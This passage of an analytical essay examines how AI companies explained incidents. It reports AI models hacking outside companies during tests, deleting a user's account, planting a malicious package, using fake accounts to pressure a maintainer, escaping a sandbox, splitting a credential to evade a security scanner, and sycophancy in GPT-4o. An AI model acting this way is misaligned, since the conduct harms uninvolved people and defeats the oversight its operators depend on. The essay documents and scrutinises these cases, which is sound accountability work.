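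Opus 4.7 had a different problem. It was willing to respect limits but almost never checked whether there were any. When asked during the attack whether the company was real, it said yes 89 percent of the time, and 75 percent of the time it also said that it had permission. When the researchers then asked who had given that permission, it admitted every time that nobody had. Evidence that the company had existed for years did not change how often the model interacted with the real site, which stayed just under 70 percent. A notice on the site forbidding access reduced the rate to 23 percent, and a similar note from the operator reduced it to zero.

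Anthropic still trusts the chain of thought and the follow-up answers more than resampling or activations, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. That preference is surprising after July. Anthropic's argument about the graders is better. Language models classified most of the results, and nobody could check them all by hand. A grader that is too strict or too lenient will distort any single percentage, but it should distort the edited and unedited runs about equally. The resampling comparisons are therefore more reliable than a figure such as 79 percent taken alone.

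### A stop that may have been luck

In July Anthropic gave as one reason for "cautious optimism" that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped on its own once it identified its target as real. The company warned that three incidents were not a controlled comparison, but wrote that the pattern was consistent with more advanced models behaving better.

Resampling made the stop look much less impressive. Anthropic restarted the research model many times from the moment the model recognized the company and let it take up to ten more actions. The model stopped in 5.5 percent of these runs. When Anthropic started eight other models from the same point, Mythos 5.1 stopped about 14 percent of the time and Mythos 5 less than 1 percent. The other six, including Opus 5, one of the newest, never stopped.

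A low stopping rate over ten actions doesn't mean the model would have gone on forever. If the model had an independent 5.5 percent chance of stopping in every ten actions, half of all runs would end within about 120 actions. But if continuing once makes a model less likely to stop later, many runs would never end on their own. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

The research model did better than Mythos 5 in other respects. It spent a long time testing whether the internet was real before reaching the wrong answer, and it admitted at least some bias every time the researchers asked. But it misread the evidence. It treated 31 percent of what it saw during those tests as signs of a real system, compared with 66 percent for a separate copy shown the same items one at a time. In replays of the deliberation, it reached the wrong conclusion three times out of four.

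### The other revisions

| Subject | July 30 | September 9 | Effect on Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Closer to an operational failure | Biased reasoning and recklessness, after a configuration error | Worse |
| Incidents | Three, in six runs | Four, in seven runs | Worse |
| Earliest incident | April | January | Worse |
| Harm done by Opus 4.7 | Took credentials and reached several hundred rows of data | Also deleted a user's account | Worse |
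| Research model's stop | Grounds for optimism | Possibly luck | Worse |
| Search | 141,006 runs | About 481 million transcripts, with no further case as severe | Better |

The July count of incidents was too low because an AI agent missed a batch of test runs. Anthropic had used the agent to find runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. SecurityWeek reported that the company came across the missed batch in August while gathering material for METR, and found the fourth incident in it.

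The wider search that followed also covered training runs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first pass selected 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, which a Claude model then reviewed. It found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is reassuring about what else Anthropic's records might contain. However, dividing seven runs by 481 million would not give a meaningful failure rate, because most of those transcripts probably come from runs in which the model had no way out of its environment.

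The fourth incident, from January, involved an early version of Opus 4.6. The model accidentally knocked out its own target by giving it an address that another machine was using. It realized that the task was now impossible and tried to end it, but the command didn't work because Anthropic had misconfigured the harness. It tried seven more times, and between attempts it broke into a third party's machine, gained administrator access and read one person's private information. Anthropic is less worried about this case than about the others, though it has studied this one less closely.

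The deleted account is a more awkward omission. In the main text of the July post, Anthropic described what Opus 4.7 had extracted and reached, and called it the most serious impact of the three incidents. Anthropic didn't mention any deletion there, so readers would have assumed that the models had copied data without destroying any. In September, Anthropic reported that in the run it studied most closely, Opus 4.7 had deleted a user's account and downloaded users' chat histories. Anthropic had the transcripts of all four runs by July 24, but the deletion was one of more than 2,000 steps in that run, and nothing public shows whether anyone had noticed it when the July post went out.

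The September assessment also contained two mistakes, which Anthropic corrected the next day. PyPI had removed the malicious package in less than an hour, not about 90 minutes, so the July figure of roughly an hour was closer. The research model had got into one neighboring system, not several. Both mistakes had made the incident look worse for Anthropic than it was.

### Replication in a simulation

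Four incidents are too few to show how a model usually behaves, so Anthropic simulated them with a capture-the-flag task on a fake but realistic internet. The task can only be solved by going outside the permitted scope. An automated auditor creates the environment and tries to draw out bad behavior. The researchers counted how often each model took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a booby-trapped package, faking an identity or breaking into a third party's system.

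| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% |
| Opus 5 | 31% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% |
| Opus 4.6 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% |

Anthropic emphasizes the drop from 82 percent for Mythos 5 to about 30 percent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But the older Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 all had lower rates than the two new models. On this test, the large improvement over Mythos 5 only brings its successors roughly back to the earlier level.

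The trend looks better in a second simulation, which tested whether models would try to break out of a sandbox during programming tasks unrelated to hacking. Mythos 5 tried in 59 percent of runs, Opus 5 in 15 percent and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 did worse than its other production models in every replication, but its own chart shows Sonnet 4.6 trying in 70 percent of runs. The discrepancy matters a little, because a problem confined to one unusual model is easier to treat as resolved.

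All of these rates are seriously flawed as evidence about the real world. In every run where Mythos 5 did severe harm, its reasoning described the setting, or at least the people in it, as fake, and this time it was right. If a model attacks a fake company because it has noticed the company is fake, it harms no one, and the 82 percent rate may be a poor guide to how often it would attack a real one. Anthropic also warns that the auditor's prodding probably raises the rates, and that it doesn't know how often impossible tasks and unclear permissions occur in practice.

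### Would isolation have been enough?

In September, Anthropic still maintained that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as planned. This is almost certainly right, since the models would have had no way to reach outside companies. Scientific American quotes Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who thinks the summer's incidents at several organizations shared a different operational failure: "You just don't test without monitoring." On August 31 Anthropic accepted much of this criticism. It had relied largely on the configuration of the environment as its single layer of defense, and for most tests it had reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

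The open connection was not the only problem with the setup. None of the prompts specified which systems were off limits. The research model lost its target because the environment automatically shut the target machine down after 24 hours, and the January model would have quit but could not. When Anthropic reran the research model from the moment it found its target gone, and gave it a command for abandoning a broken task without penalty, it used the command within four turns every time. Such a command might well have prevented that break-in, even with the same model and open connection.

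Another test shows that the setup can't be the whole explanation. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models in late July. It deliberately gave the models internet access, so no false statement about a sealed environment could have misled them. In 10 of the runs, agents took unauthorized action against real people and organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

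AISI had not told the models to stay off the internet, so the limits were unclear in its test too. But the institute's follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026), found the same kind of reasoning that Anthropic had found. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for treating its targets as simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar behavior to a lesser degree. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues advise evaluators to count such behavior as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation, advice that would have been useful to Anthropic in July.

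Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) came out on October 23, the same day as the institute's study. Both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about why newer models did better. The improvement may come from better training, or the newer models may have noticed they were being tested. A model that notices a test may apparently attack because nothing seems real, or behave well because it expects to be graded. Either effect makes the 30 percent figures hard to apply to the next real incident.

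The experiments also cast doubt on one of the operational remedies. In July, Anthropic thought Claude would probably never have gone onto the internet if the prompt had specified which systems were in scope. When researchers later tested reminders of the scope, Mythos 5 stopped 90 percent of the time if the reminder came just before a harmful step, but only 40 percent of the time if it came three of the model's own turns earlier. A rule at the start of the task might work better than these figures suggest, because it could keep the model from choosing a harmful plan. But the rule would have had to keep influencing the model throughout the PyPI run, which lasted almost 1,900 actions.

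Anthropic considers these behaviors unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack. The escape attempts in ordinary programming tasks are some evidence against this, although those tasks also could not be finished without testing the sandbox's limits.

Anthropic could not find a root cause for the biased reasoning, but it found a decision that probably made it worse. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with early forms of exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. Researchers suspected that these exercises made the model lazy, and employees found the version without them much more usable. That version did slightly worse on alignment tests, though the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Anthropic released it and now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake. In a later experiment,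 a copy that received more of this training scored a median of 2 for biased reasoning on a ten-point scale where 10 is worst, compared with 4 for the released Mythos 5. So the fault in the model also goes back to a choice people made under ordinary commercial pressure and with poor information.

Both causes therefore hold. Real companies got hurt because the connection was open, while the models' dispositions explain why they used it to look for victims and kept going. The July wording made readers choose between the two causes. The August 31 wording, which described an operational failure "as well as" two alignment issues, fits the evidence better, and Anthropic adopted it before finishing most of its experiments.

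### Was speed the reason?

Anthropic says it made the July error because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. It found them on July 23 and 24 and published on July 30. Nobody could have designed, run and checked the September experiments in that time, and waiting for them would have kept the public uninformed until September. Benign explanations are also a sensible first guess. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten cases in which a model's alarming behavior turned out to have an innocent or less sinister explanation.

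Haste explains why Anthropic lacked the experiments, but not why it wrote as if it had done them. "Claude's reasoning described the registry as simulated" takes no longer to write than "Claude believed the registry was simulated", and would have needed no correction. Elsewhere in the post, Anthropic said the line between operational and alignment failures was not perfectly sharp, and warned against reading too much into three incidents. But it didn't qualify its statements about belief, even though its diagnosis depended on them.

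AISI had about as much time but left the question open. It published its first report on August 4, a week after it discovered the activity. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI's researchers wrote that they were not yet sure when the agent had understood that its actions were real, or how far it had believed it was in a fictional test. AISI had less at stake because it hadn't built the model, but its report shows that an organization can disclose an incident within a week without guessing at the model's state of mind.

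Anthropic's own system cards also gave it reasons for doubt. The Mythos 5 system card, published before the incidents came to light, included tests showing that models don't always write down everything they are thinking. Earlier system cards had described milder forms of both behaviors. Fable 5 had made excuses for fixing prices in a simulated business after calling the practice unethical, and Mythos Preview had searched a computer's running processes for users' credentials. Anthropic could therefore have considered the alternative without running any experiments, though none of this proves it knew that the diagnosis in its July post was too mild.

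The placement of the diagnosis also counts against Anthropic, which listed "operational failure" as one of four ways its incidents differed from OpenAI's. Two of these differences have held up: Anthropic found the incidents by searching its own records, and its models used an open connection, while OpenAI's exploited an unknown flaw. The other two, the diagnosis and the claim that the newest model stopped, have held up less well, and they reflected best on Claude.

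In Anthropic's favor, it made the correction itself, prominently and within six weeks. It ran experiments that could have embarrassed it and published the embarrassing results. It also released the Mythos 5 transcript so that others could check its reading of the worst case. In the tally, this counts as a case where the company revised its own account of the cause for the worse. The original claim should have carried a warning, but it looks more like wishful thinking than concealment.

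### METR's inquiry

By September 9 Anthropic had signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of all four incidents, with wide access to transcripts and staff. The initial eight-week term ended in early November, and the two sides could extend it. METR does not appear to have published any findings on the incidents by early December 2026.

METR has published other work on Anthropic in the meantime that is easy to confuse with this inquiry. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses part of the August risk report using only that report's text. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) covers how much AI is speeding up the company's research.

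The September diagnosis of the four incidents therefore still depends on Anthropic's experiments on its own models, with some support from AISI's study of a related case. Outsiders can read the PyPI transcript, but they would need METR, or someone else with access to Anthropic's staff, to ask whether anyone at the company had noticed the deleted account before July 30.

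## Naming the cause: a single person, change or user

Anthropic's July diagnosis depended on a claim about its models' beliefs that later experiments undermined. A company can also mislead readers with an accurate diagnosis if it names what triggered the failure but leaves out the conditions that let the failure do harm.

Suppose the invented clinic company explains that an employee entered a wrong setting, which sent patients' notes to the wrong clinics. That may be true, but somebody else will probably make the same mistake if anyone on the staff can change the setting without a second person reviewing it, and the assistant never checks whether a patient belongs to the clinic it is writing to. The employee's mistake was the immediate cause, but it affected 200 patients because those checks were missing.

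One way to spot such explanations is to ask whether removing only the named cause would have prevented the next similar failure. It wouldn't have if the clinic company dismissed the employee and changed nothing else. The test is fair only for conditions the company could have changed, since every failure has countless others. The result also depends on what counts as "similar", because any company will fail the test under a broad enough definition. A company that fails the test has given an incomplete explanation, perhaps in good faith. It may even have repaired the conditions it didn't mention, which comparing the stated cause with the list of fixes can reveal.

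Microsoft's explanations for the failures of two early chatbots differ in how much they help prevent similar failures. In 2016 it blamed Tay's racist tweets on a coordinated attack by users. Any chatbot that talks to the public on Twitter will meet people who want to provoke it, so banning those particular users would not have protected the next one. In 2023 Microsoft blamed very long conversations for the strange replies of Bing Chat, the chatbot in its search engine. This explanation was more useful because a company can limit the length of every conversation, but it still didn't explain why the model went wrong in long ones.

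### Grok in February and May 2025

In February 2025, users noticed that the system prompt for Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, contained an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Fortune (2025) reported that xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin blamed "an employee pushing a change to the prompt that they thought would help". Babuschkin added that this person had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". He said that Musk had played no part and that xAI had removed the instruction as soon as users pointed it out. No later evidence contradicts either claim.

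But some of Babuschkin's own remarks suggested a problem beyond one employee. He said the employee hadn't asked anyone for confirmation and, according to eWeek, that code reviewers had missed the change. VentureBeat quoted a former xAI engineer, Benjamin De Kraker, who asked, "People can make changes to Grok's system prompt without review?"

Three months later, on May 14, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to questions about baseball, animals and taxes. xAI attributed this to an "unauthorized modification" of the prompt. In a passage quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), the company admitted that someone had circumvented its "existing code review process for prompt changes". Undoing the February change, or dismissing the employee who made it, would not have prevented the May modification.

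The May explanation was better than the February one because xAI named the weak review process as well as the change. It promised extra checks on employees who edit the prompt and began to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub. It didn't name the person responsible, whose identity Gizmodo called "a real mystery". Grok had also expressed doubts that month about how many Jews the Nazis murdered, and The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had not clarified whether the same change caused this. If something else did, xAI had explained only part of what went wrong.

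### "Independent of the underlying language model"

On July 8, 2025, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The next day, Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which put much of the blame on users. According to PC Gamer, he later blamed "a system prompt regression", meaning a change that had made the prompt worse.

Within days, xAI (2025) published a much more detailed postmortem. The company gave the root cause as "an update to a code path upstream of the @grok bot" and stressed that this was "independent of the underlying language model". For 16 hours, the update had added old instructions to Grok's usual ones, including instructions to reply to posts "just like a human" and not to be "afraid to offend people who are politically correct".

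xAI had good evidence that these instructions triggered the behavior. Its engineers ran ablations, experiments in which they take out one part at a time to see what changes, and traced the posts to three lines. The company also said that no other service using its models had the problem. The timing fits too. As Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reported, xAI had added a line to Grok's published prompt over the July 4 weekend, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". That line looks like an obvious suspect, but the posts about Hitler appeared some days after it and only hours after the code update.

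The new line may still have contributed, but xAI's postmortem doesn't mention it. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reported that after the antisemitic posts, xAI removed such permissions from the prompt for Grok 3, the model involved. The prompt for Grok 3's replacement, Grok 4, included a similar permission.

The claim of independence is accurate about where xAI's engineers made the change. But many readers would take it to mean that the model was not at fault, which the ablations can't establish. They show that this model behaved badly with the three lines and better without them. The lines told it to sound human and risk giving offense, which is far from asking it to praise Hitler. To find out whether they would affect any model the same way, xAI would have had to test them on others, and it reported no such test.

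Outside experts thought the model's training had probably played a part. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) quotes Patrick Hall of George Washington University, who wasn't surprised by the toxic posts because developers initially train these models on unfiltered online data. Rival chatbots are trained this way too, so it can't be the whole explanation. Hall also thought xAI's changes had encouraged the behavior.

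Grok 4 came out on July 9. When users asked for its opinion on subjects such as abortion or the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, it often searched X for Musk's posts before answering, though nothing in its system prompt told it to. xAI wrote that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, the company said the model reasoned that it had no opinions as an AI, and so looked up what Musk or xAI might have said. The statement also said that, as an aftereffect of the July 8 episode, Grok 4 searched the internet when asked for its surname, found the "MechaHitler" meme and gave that as its name.

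Removing the old code could not have prevented Grok 4 from consulting Musk's posts. But Grok 4 was a different model with a different fault, so it is debatable whether this counts as the next similar failure. It has more in common with the February incident, in which an instruction shielded Musk from criticism, although Grok 4 deferred to him without any instruction.

If a "similar" failure means an instruction xAI had not approved reached Grok, the February and May explanations fail the test and the July one passes. The May safeguards covered people who edit the prompt, but the July instructions got in through old code that nobody had meant to activate. If "similar" means Grok gave slanted or offensive political answers, all three explanations fail.

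### Amazon and the coding agent

Amazon and the Financial Times disagreed about whether to blame an engineer or the AI tool the engineer was using. In February 2026 the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* described a 13-hour interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business. It happened after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes to a system that customers use to examine their costs. Amazon published a rebuttal the next day.

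| Point | Financial Times' sources | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| What went wrong | Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment" | An engineer's role had broader permissions than expected |
| Approval | The engineers didn't need a second person's approval, as they normally would | Kiro asks for authorization by default |
| Size | Small but "entirely foreseeable" | One service in one region, with no customer inquiries |
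| Earlier outage | Another Amazon AI tool, Q Developer, was involved | User error, and outside AWS |

Amazon's account and the Financial Times's are mostly compatible. In its rebuttal, Amazon doesn't deny that Kiro deleted the environment, and the newspaper had already reported the company's view that this was "user error, not AI error". The engineer's permissions made the deletion possible and, if the newspaper's sources are right, Kiro chose to delete the environment.

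Amazon argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand, and that AI's involvement was a "coincidence". Gizmodo replied that although a person could have made the error, an AI agent did. AI's involvement was a coincidence only if an engineer with the same permissions would have been as likely to delete a live system to fix it. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it gave no incident rates for changes made with and without them, which would be a good way to check.

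Correcting one engineer's permissions would have prevented this outage, but another engineer with broad permissions could still have handed a similar job to Kiro. Amazon seems to have recognized this, since it required peer review for access to live systems and gave staff more training. Its fixes therefore address a missing safeguard that the phrase "user error" doesn't mention.

Amazon's rebuttal called the claim that a second, earlier event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. If so, the Financial Times got the location wrong, but Amazon does not deny that there was a second event.

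In March, Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in one week, including an outage of nearly six hours. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quoted an internal briefing note about a "trend of incidents" that listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among its features. The note also listed new uses of AI "for which best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established" as a contributing factor. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reported that the newspaper had seen two versions of the note, and that someone had deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting. CNBC also reported the deletion, according to Fortune (2026).

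Amazon answered that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, that none involved AI-written code, and that in the one case "the cause was unrelated to AI". Yet in the same statement it said that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. These claims are hard to reconcile unless Amazon means that the real cause was its own systems, which "allowed an engineering team user error to have broader impact than it should have". Companies often omit deeper conditions like this, and Amazon deserves some credit for naming it. But it played down the trigger, which was the AI tool's bad advice. A deeper explanation can also be reassuring if it draws attention away from a product the company is selling.

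The deleted reference shows that someone at Amazon had considered AI a factor, but that person may have been wrong, and a colleague may have removed the reference because the evidence was poor. Amazon also says the Financial Times corrected some of its initial claims about the March outages.

Outsiders still can't tell whether an engineer approved the December deletion or Kiro carried it out unprompted. Amazon's internal postmortem of that outage would probably contain the answer. The Financial Times reported that the March briefing note required junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes, but Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements.

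### The rule OpenAI didn't mention

OpenAI published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) on July 20, 2026, the day before it announced the attack on Hugging Face. The report covers a different problem, the behavior of an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. In one test, the model had to train a small language model in as few steps as possible and post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The test was a public benchmark, and the model instead followed the benchmark's instructions, which told participants to submit their results on GitHub. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, got out and posted the result, which other participants used in their entries before OpenAI could stop them.

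In another case, the model tried to retrieve private solutions that other systems had submitted. When a security scanner blocked it for using a login credential, it split the credential into two disguised pieces and reassembled them later. It wrote that it did this to get around the scanner.

OpenAI mainly blamed the model's persistence, since earlier models had given up at such obstacles. It also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks. The company suspended access, trained the model to retain instructions better, and built a monitor that follows a whole session, because steps that look acceptable one at a time can add up to something nobody would approve. OpenAI admitted that its existing tests had missed these problems, so its explanation identifies much more than a single trigger.

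However, a verification engineer who has spent decades testing chips and self-driving vehicles noticed that OpenAI's report never mentions the Model Spec, the company's public rulebook for its models. The Model Spec covers both mistakes in the GitHub case. Under its rules, an explicit instruction from the person in charge takes priority over instructions found in the task material, and in ambiguous cases a model should ask before it does something costly or irreversible. The engineer argued that in safety-critical engineering, it is a classic warning sign when tests miss a violation of a written requirement and the public explanation doesn't mention that requirement, because the testing process itself may be at fault.

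The engineer later examined OpenAI's published tests for the Model Spec. They included 47 prompts for the general rule on conflicting instructions, but none for the clause that best fits the GitHub case, which covers users who implicitly delegate authority to other material. OpenAI also uses internal tests, so the real gap may be smaller.

The missing rule affects how much persistence can explain. OpenAI wrote that earlier models had ended up "giving up on the PR part", meaning the GitHub submission, which suggests that they also tried to submit their results there. If so, the tendency to follow the wrong instruction was older than the new model's persistence. A less persistent model might make the same choice whenever it had access to GitHub, without having to escape from anything. The memory training would help if the model had forgotten the instruction about Slack, but OpenAI doesn't say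 whether the model forgot that instruction or overrode it.

OpenAI tested its new safeguards by replaying a small number of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. The replays are reasonable evidence about failures OpenAI had already seen. To look for other failures, its testers could have taken the rule the model broke and invented new conflicts between a user's instructions and those in the task, some early in a session and some after many hours of work.

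## Declaring the problem fixed

OpenAI replayed the situations in which its long-running model had misbehaved, so it could report how much of the misbehavior its new safeguards caught. Many claims that a failure is fixed come without such a test. When a company calls a failure "fixed," it may mean that it withdrew the change that triggered the failure, that the symptom stopped, that it removed the cause, or that it tested whether the failure would happen again.

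### What each claim needs

At the invented clinic company, where a wrong setting sent patients' notes to the wrong clinics, the four claims would look like this:

| Meaning of "fixed" | At the clinic company | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Change withdrawn | Engineers restored the old setting | A dated record of which version ran when |
| Symptom stopped | No more notes went to the wrong clinics | The same count, made in the same way, before and after |
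| Cause removed | Nobody can change the setting without a second person's review | An experiment in which the failure disappears without the cause and returns with it |
| Recurrence tested for | Staff enter wrong settings on purpose and check that no notes go out | New tests, including one that would have caught the original failure |

None of these claims guarantees the next. Restoring the old setting stops the symptom only if the old setting was sound. The symptom may also stop by luck, or because the clinics sent fewer notes that week. So readers may assume the strongest claim is true when the company has truthfully made only the weakest.

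### Two posts about one rollback

OpenAI finished releasing its flattering GPT-4o update on Friday, April 25, 2025. In response to complaints, it changed the system prompt on Sunday night. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

In its first post, on April 29, OpenAI told users they now had "an earlier version with more balanced behavior". Its brief explanation about short-term feedback would have led readers to think that OpenAI had made a mistake in training and discovered it after release.

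In its May 2 post, OpenAI said it had no pre-release test for sycophancy, so it had to weigh its expert testers' doubts against the good results from its other tests and user trials. It chose to release, a decision it now called "the wrong call".

This counts in the tally as a revision for the worse, made by the company itself within three days. Haste can explain why the first post was short, but not why it left out the testers, because whoever approved the release knew about their doubts before April 25.

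The account got worse again seven months later, when the New York Times published *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), an investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four of them said that users who tried the update, known inside the company as HH, were more likely to come back to ChatGPT every day. The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to validate people and to keep them talking. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

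That account seems to conflict with the May 2 post, in which OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Both accounts could be accurate if the team discussed sycophancy on Slack but never entered it in the formal test results. Even then, OpenAI's wording made the warning sound vaguer than it seems to have been.

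### The version OpenAI restored

The restored version, called GG, was from late March. Altman wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", and GG was one of those updates. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't go back further because it would have lost GG's gains in math, science and coding.

"More balanced" was therefore true by comparison with HH, but neither post tells readers that the restored version had the same fault. OpenAI knew about the fault, because Altman, its chief executive, had acknowledged it. *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025) quoted a version of his remark in Fortune on May 1. In its post the next day, OpenAI promised to explain the known limitations of future updates but did not mention this existing one.

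In OpenAI's defense, its chief executive announced the flaw publicly, so the company was not hiding it. GG was also a reasonable choice for an emergency, because hundreds of millions of people had used it for a month and an older version might have caused other problems.

GG's flattery also exposes a gap in OpenAI's explanation. In its May 2 post, OpenAI blamed the combined changes in the April update, including a new reward signal based on users' ratings, for weakening the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. If GG was already sycophantic without those changes, the changes can explain why the flattery got worse but not where it came from. Altman had been receiving odd emails since March, before the update, from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

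The fault was probably milder in GG, because GG had been in use for weeks without the ridicule that HH drew within two days. But OpenAI has published no sycophancy score for HH, and the model was available for less than a week, so nobody outside the company can say how much milder it was in GG.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) has the best published figure for the later GPT-4o. On a test where lower is better, "the most recent GPT-4o" scored 0.145 and the standard version of GPT-5 scored 0.052. OpenAI may have changed GPT-4o again between May and August, so the 0.145 doesn't necessarily describe GG.

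In the same document, OpenAI disclosed that its remedy for the version it kept was a new system prompt, and that such changes have "a more limited impact" than further training. Goldman reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompts from before and after the rollback. By that account, the old prompt included an instruction to "match the user's vibe" and the new one included an instruction to avoid "sycophantic flattery". OpenAI had thus withdrawn the change and reduced the symptom, but it had not removed the cause from GPT-4o and never claimed to have done so.

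Outsiders could have settled some of this by testing the versions side by side. Developers can usually pay for access to a snapshot, a dated copy of a model that doesn't change. But *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) points out that OpenAI never released a snapshot of the later GPT-4o, although it said in March 2025 that it planned to. The newest snapshot dates from November 2024, before any of the updates in dispute.

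### A fix that held

OpenAI eventually trained against sycophancy. For GPT-5, it scored responses to realistic conversations by how sycophantic they were and used the score as a reward. OpenAI reported that in early trials with real users, sycophancy was 69 percent less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75 percent less common among paying users.

A model trained on a score should do well on it, so someone else needed to check these figures. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, had warned in May that training might only teach a model "don't be sycophantic when it'll be obvious".

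*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) provides such a check. The researchers had another AI model, Kimi K2, play a user drifting into conspiracy theories, mania or pseudoscience. Research assistants pasted its messages into ChatGPT by hand, for 20 turns in each of 14 scenarios. They graded every reply for four kinds of bad behavior, including sycophancy and treating a delusion as true, and for four kinds of good behavior, such as pushing back. GPT-4o showed three times as much bad behavior per turn as GPT-5, after weighting for severity.

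Two other groups ran tests that OpenAI didn't design, and their results were consistent with its claim of a large improvement. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the nonprofit Common Sense Media, found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, and an MIT lab found it significantly better in simulated crises.

GPT-5 still averaged nearly one sycophantic act per turn in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, but this doesn't contradict OpenAI's modest claim of "meaningful improvement", which came with a promise of more work. The study is also small, with one simulated user and only 14 conversations for each model in the chat product.

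Ordinary one-sidedness seems to have changed much less. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that every chatbot it tested, including the leading models of September 2026, gave people more arguments for a choice they already favored than against it, with no significant trend since 2024. So the improvement in GPT-5 appears to be real for conversations that are going badly wrong, but we can infer little from it about everyday advice.

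OpenAI later made bolder claims. The company said in its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) that an October 3 update had reduced unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65 to 80 percent. That figure covers ChatGPT's default model, by then GPT-5, but not GPT-4o, which some subscribers were still using. In mid-October Altman wrote that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and he used that claim to justify making ChatGPT friendlier again. Yet the Stanford team had found that GPT-5 missed harmful patterns that build up over a long conversation. OpenAI replied that it had made its safeguards in long conversations meaningfully more reliable.

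### Lawsuits and a retirement

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, restored it for paying subscribers after they protested, and retired it from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) justified the retirement by saying that newer models now had the warmth people liked in GPT-4o and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. The announcement doesn't mention sycophancy or harm.

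The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI officials said in internal meetings that GPT-4o's potential for harm was difficult to contain and that they preferred to move users to safer models. These reasons can all be true. But if the report is right, OpenAI never managed to fix GPT-4o and ended the problem by removing it.

By then a California judge had decided to consolidate 13 lawsuits over ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide, had breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed another person. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in April 2025, filed one of the earliest suits. Raine had begun talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March, before OpenAI released HH, so rolling back HH could not have fixed whatever part the chatbot played in his death.

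The facts in the later record are not all equally secure:

| Claim | Source | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| The March version was also too sycophantic | Altman, on X | Admitted |
| Safeguards can "degrade" in long conversations | OpenAI, after the Raine lawsuit | Admitted |
| A team discussed HH's sycophancy on Slack | Three employees, to the New York Times | Reported |
| OpenAI kept GG for its technical gains | The New York Times | Reported |
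| Officials found GPT-4o's harms hard to contain | The Wall Street Journal | Reported |
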